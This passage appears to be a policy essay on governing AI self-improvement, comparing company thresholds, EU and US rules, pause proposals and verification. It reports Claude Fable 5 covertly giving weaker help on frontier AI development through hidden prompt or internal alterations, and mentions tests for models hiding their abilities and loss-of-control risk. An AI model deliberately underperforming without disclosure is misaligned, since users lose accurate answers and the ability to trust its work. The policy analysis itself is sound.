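This is the firmest promise of the three, but the speed test would trigger the halt very late. Four weeks per generation is too short for even one six-week evaluation, and if the pace has to last three months, three generations will pass before the test is met. The halt would come in time only if OpenAI recognized a superhuman AI researcher first.

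OpenAI's handling of hacking skills suggests that it might act sooner. In 2026, it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a new model, and it announced this the next day. Acting when an ability cannot be ruled out is much more cautious than waiting for several months of extreme speed.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets separate thresholds for accelerating AI development and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The company recommends stronger protection of the model's weights at each level. It also reviews a safety case (a structured argument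 that the risks are acceptable) before public release and before large-scale internal use, where a model can already help build its successor.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Test of ability | Replaces all its researchers and research engineers | A superhuman research scientist | Replaces any team working on AI |
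| Test of speed | 2 times the earlier pace, and likely to rise | 5 times the 2024 pace, for several months | "Substantially" above historical rates |
| Main response | More monitoring, security and outside review | A halt until it has specified safeguards | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Has it been reached? | No (September 2026) | GPT-5 was below even High (August 2025) | Not by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

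The last two judgments are old, and OpenAI's researchers now rely on AI much more than they did then. A chart from the company, described by the software developer Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. The chart measures what the agents cost rather than how much they helped, but the High level was meant to cover this sort of change.

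### Vague thresholds, judged by the companies themselves

Critics say companies can interpret these thresholds however they like. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI hasn't explained what would make a research scientist "superhuman", given that models already beat people at many narrow tasks. The word "substantially" in Google DeepMind's threshold has the same problem.

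Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more precise, but the company has revised it four times since adding it in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with the lower level set at the ability to fully automate entry-level research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It rewrote the whole policy later that month. In April it clarified that "doubling" in the threshold meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity.

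The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose models still improve by 10 points a year, as they did before, but would now improve by only five without AI's help. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise be, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed because the overall pace hasn't risen. This is reasonable if the threshold is meant to protect time for testing, since testers have as long with each generation as before. It is less reassuring if the threshold is meant to ensure that people understand how their models came about, because AI would now be responsible for half the progress.

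Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects companies to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it without seeming dangerous. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed the threshold. He would still like them to honor thresholds that seem wrong in a particular case, because otherwise the thresholds aren't really commitments.

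The main defense of flexible thresholds is that nobody knows enough to write good fixed ones. Anthropic admits that the start of rapid self-improvement has been difficult to define, and it publishes each change with its reasons. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) found that the researchers he interviewed disagreed about which thresholds should trigger government action. A precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain risk less well. This uncertainty is a good reason to revise thresholds, but a weaker reason to let a company make revisions that benefit it.

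The companies also decide whether they have crossed their own thresholds. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for hiding its abilities, but none tested it for self-improvement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy by February, so the company based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

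Anthropic uses outside reviewers to check its risk reports. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete version of the report, and they can publish their disagreements. METR also tested Mythos 5 before its release and reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's. But a full outside review is required only if Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the research threshold and that the public report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for one. Outside review is a real check, and METR's reviews show that an outsider can criticize the company in public, but it still depends mostly on Anthropic's own judgment.

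### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has also tried to slow AI research by other people. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use. In the system card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Unlike the limits on hacking and biology, these limits were hidden. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce the quality by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Willison quotes Anthropic as expecting this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

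The company adopted the policy because it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. But researchers who received a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or was being deliberately limited. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included people who normally side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies.

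Within two days Anthropic apologized and stopped hiding the limits, but it kept them in place. Flagged requests in its apps now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to Fable through their own software get a refusal with a reason. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained that a visible limit takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. The company said it had chosen hidden limits to release the model quickly, and that this was "the wrong tradeoff".

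Jeremy Howard, who founded the research group fast.ai, had a more basic objection. Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research, he argued, so the frontier would keep moving and Anthropic's lead would grow. Howard doesn't want self-improvement to slow down, but he argued that a company that does should give everyone else access to its best model and forbid its own researchers to use it. His proposal would reduce the concentration of power, but it wouldn't stop progress, as he claimed it would. A second company could use the best model to build a better one, which the first company could then use to do the same.

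Anthropic's limits probably provide little extra time either. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, and anyone who triggers the limits can still use Opus 4.8. The limits make it harder for smaller developers to catch up, which is useful if those developers are careless, but they don't give anyone more time to test the next Claude model.

### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model under the criteria in Annex XIII. These include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it can learn new and distinct tasks, how autonomous it is, and what tools it can use.

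The ability to acquire skills therefore counts toward stricter supervision, but the law doesn't forbid or limit it. A developer in this group must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The criterion applies to the model, so it isn't clear how far it covers learning in the harness. An agent such as Hermes can gain a procedure every day while the underlying model stays the same.

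The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more explicit. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. The abilities they should consider as sources of risk include learning new tasks adaptively, self-improvement, and automating AI research. Signatories must also always assess four specific risks. One is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code lists self-improvement as one of the causes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has levels for the same four risks.

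Signatories set their own acceptable level of risk, but they have to justify it to the EU's AI Office. With some exceptions, they also need independent evaluators, which goes further than OpenAI's own framework on self-improvement. But they can give the AI Office their report on a new model as late as the day it goes on sale, and there is no fixed waiting period after that. The rules require enough time for a proper evaluation, but no minimum time between one generation of models and the next.

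### Proposals in the US Congress

GovAI says that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials can learn something from these summaries about the stage when a model can first help build its successor, but the requirement doesn't let them delay that stage.

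By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which could give testers as long as they need. But a release rule alone doesn't cover the weeks or months when the company's own researchers are already using the model.

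The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to addressing self-improvement. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal models, and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. No other company rule, law or bill described here includes such limits or would directly protect the time between capability levels.

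To enforce a limit on the pace of AI progress, regulators would have to be able to measure it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the data, so Anthropic could be well under a limit of twice the old pace or well over it. Counting new models wouldn't solve this, because a company could release fewer models with larger improvements in each. Regulators would need tests that companies couldn't train for, as well as access to unreleased models. Government evaluators inside the companies could help with both.

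Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. In the 26-week example, that is enough time for three generations of models, or six if development runs twice as fast.

### Proposals for a pause

Anthropic expects it would join a pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It says a meaningful pause would have to include well-funded developers in more than one country, all stopping under the same conditions. The company wants to help build the systems these developers would need to check on one another.

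In an open statement in 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies warned that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Field, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. Anthropic and OpenAI formally endorsed the statement.

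The statement asks only for the ability to slow down, not an actual slowdown, which is probably why so many people building the technology supported it. It doesn't commit any company to stop at a particular point, so it provides no extra time until somebody builds the tools and governments agree to use them.

The obvious objection to a pause is that rivals will continue. Nolan thinks a coordinated pause is unlikely while several of the companies are racing to go public. She also reports that some people suspect Anthropic's motives because it published its proposal a week after filing to go public itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agrees with the warning but says Anthropic understates how hard the technology will be to control.

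Defenders reply that this is why the promise has to be conditional. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Critics of the February rewrite, such as a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answer that the company presented its earlier promise as unconditional, so the change is massive. Both points are fair. A conditional promise may well be the better policy, but it protects nobody until the conditions are met, and Anthropic's rivals can reason the same way.

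OpenAI has allowed itself similar flexibility. Fortune (2025) reported that, under its revised 2025 framework, OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. If every company makes an exception for what its rivals do, one careless release can loosen the rules for all of them.

### Could anyone check?

Outsiders cannot yet confirm that the AI a company is training isn't improving itself. Anthropic points out that training runs are hard to detect because the chips and electricity they use have many other purposes, and that verifying a run has stopped is even harder.

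Self-improvement makes this even harder. In a method like Absolute Zero, the model spends much of its time attempting exercises, and from outside a data center this could look much like a model answering customers. The Darwin Gödel Machine trained no model, so an inspector looking for training runs would have found nothing.

Field replies that verification is possible but the infrastructure doesn't yet exist on a large scale. He wants the US government to fund the research. He also recommends that the government run its own tests of how long a task AI can complete, and that company leaders testify under oath about self-improvement. The people he interviewed agreed that governments need to see more of what happens inside the companies, even when they disagreed about where to set the limits.

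An agreement also might not require proof that no self-improvement is going on. Countries verified limits on missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty without needing to know everything their rivals' weapons engineers were doing. Inspectors could similarly check that the largest training runs had stopped. This would slow the development of new models, which uses most of the computing, though companies could still improve the harnesses around their existing models.
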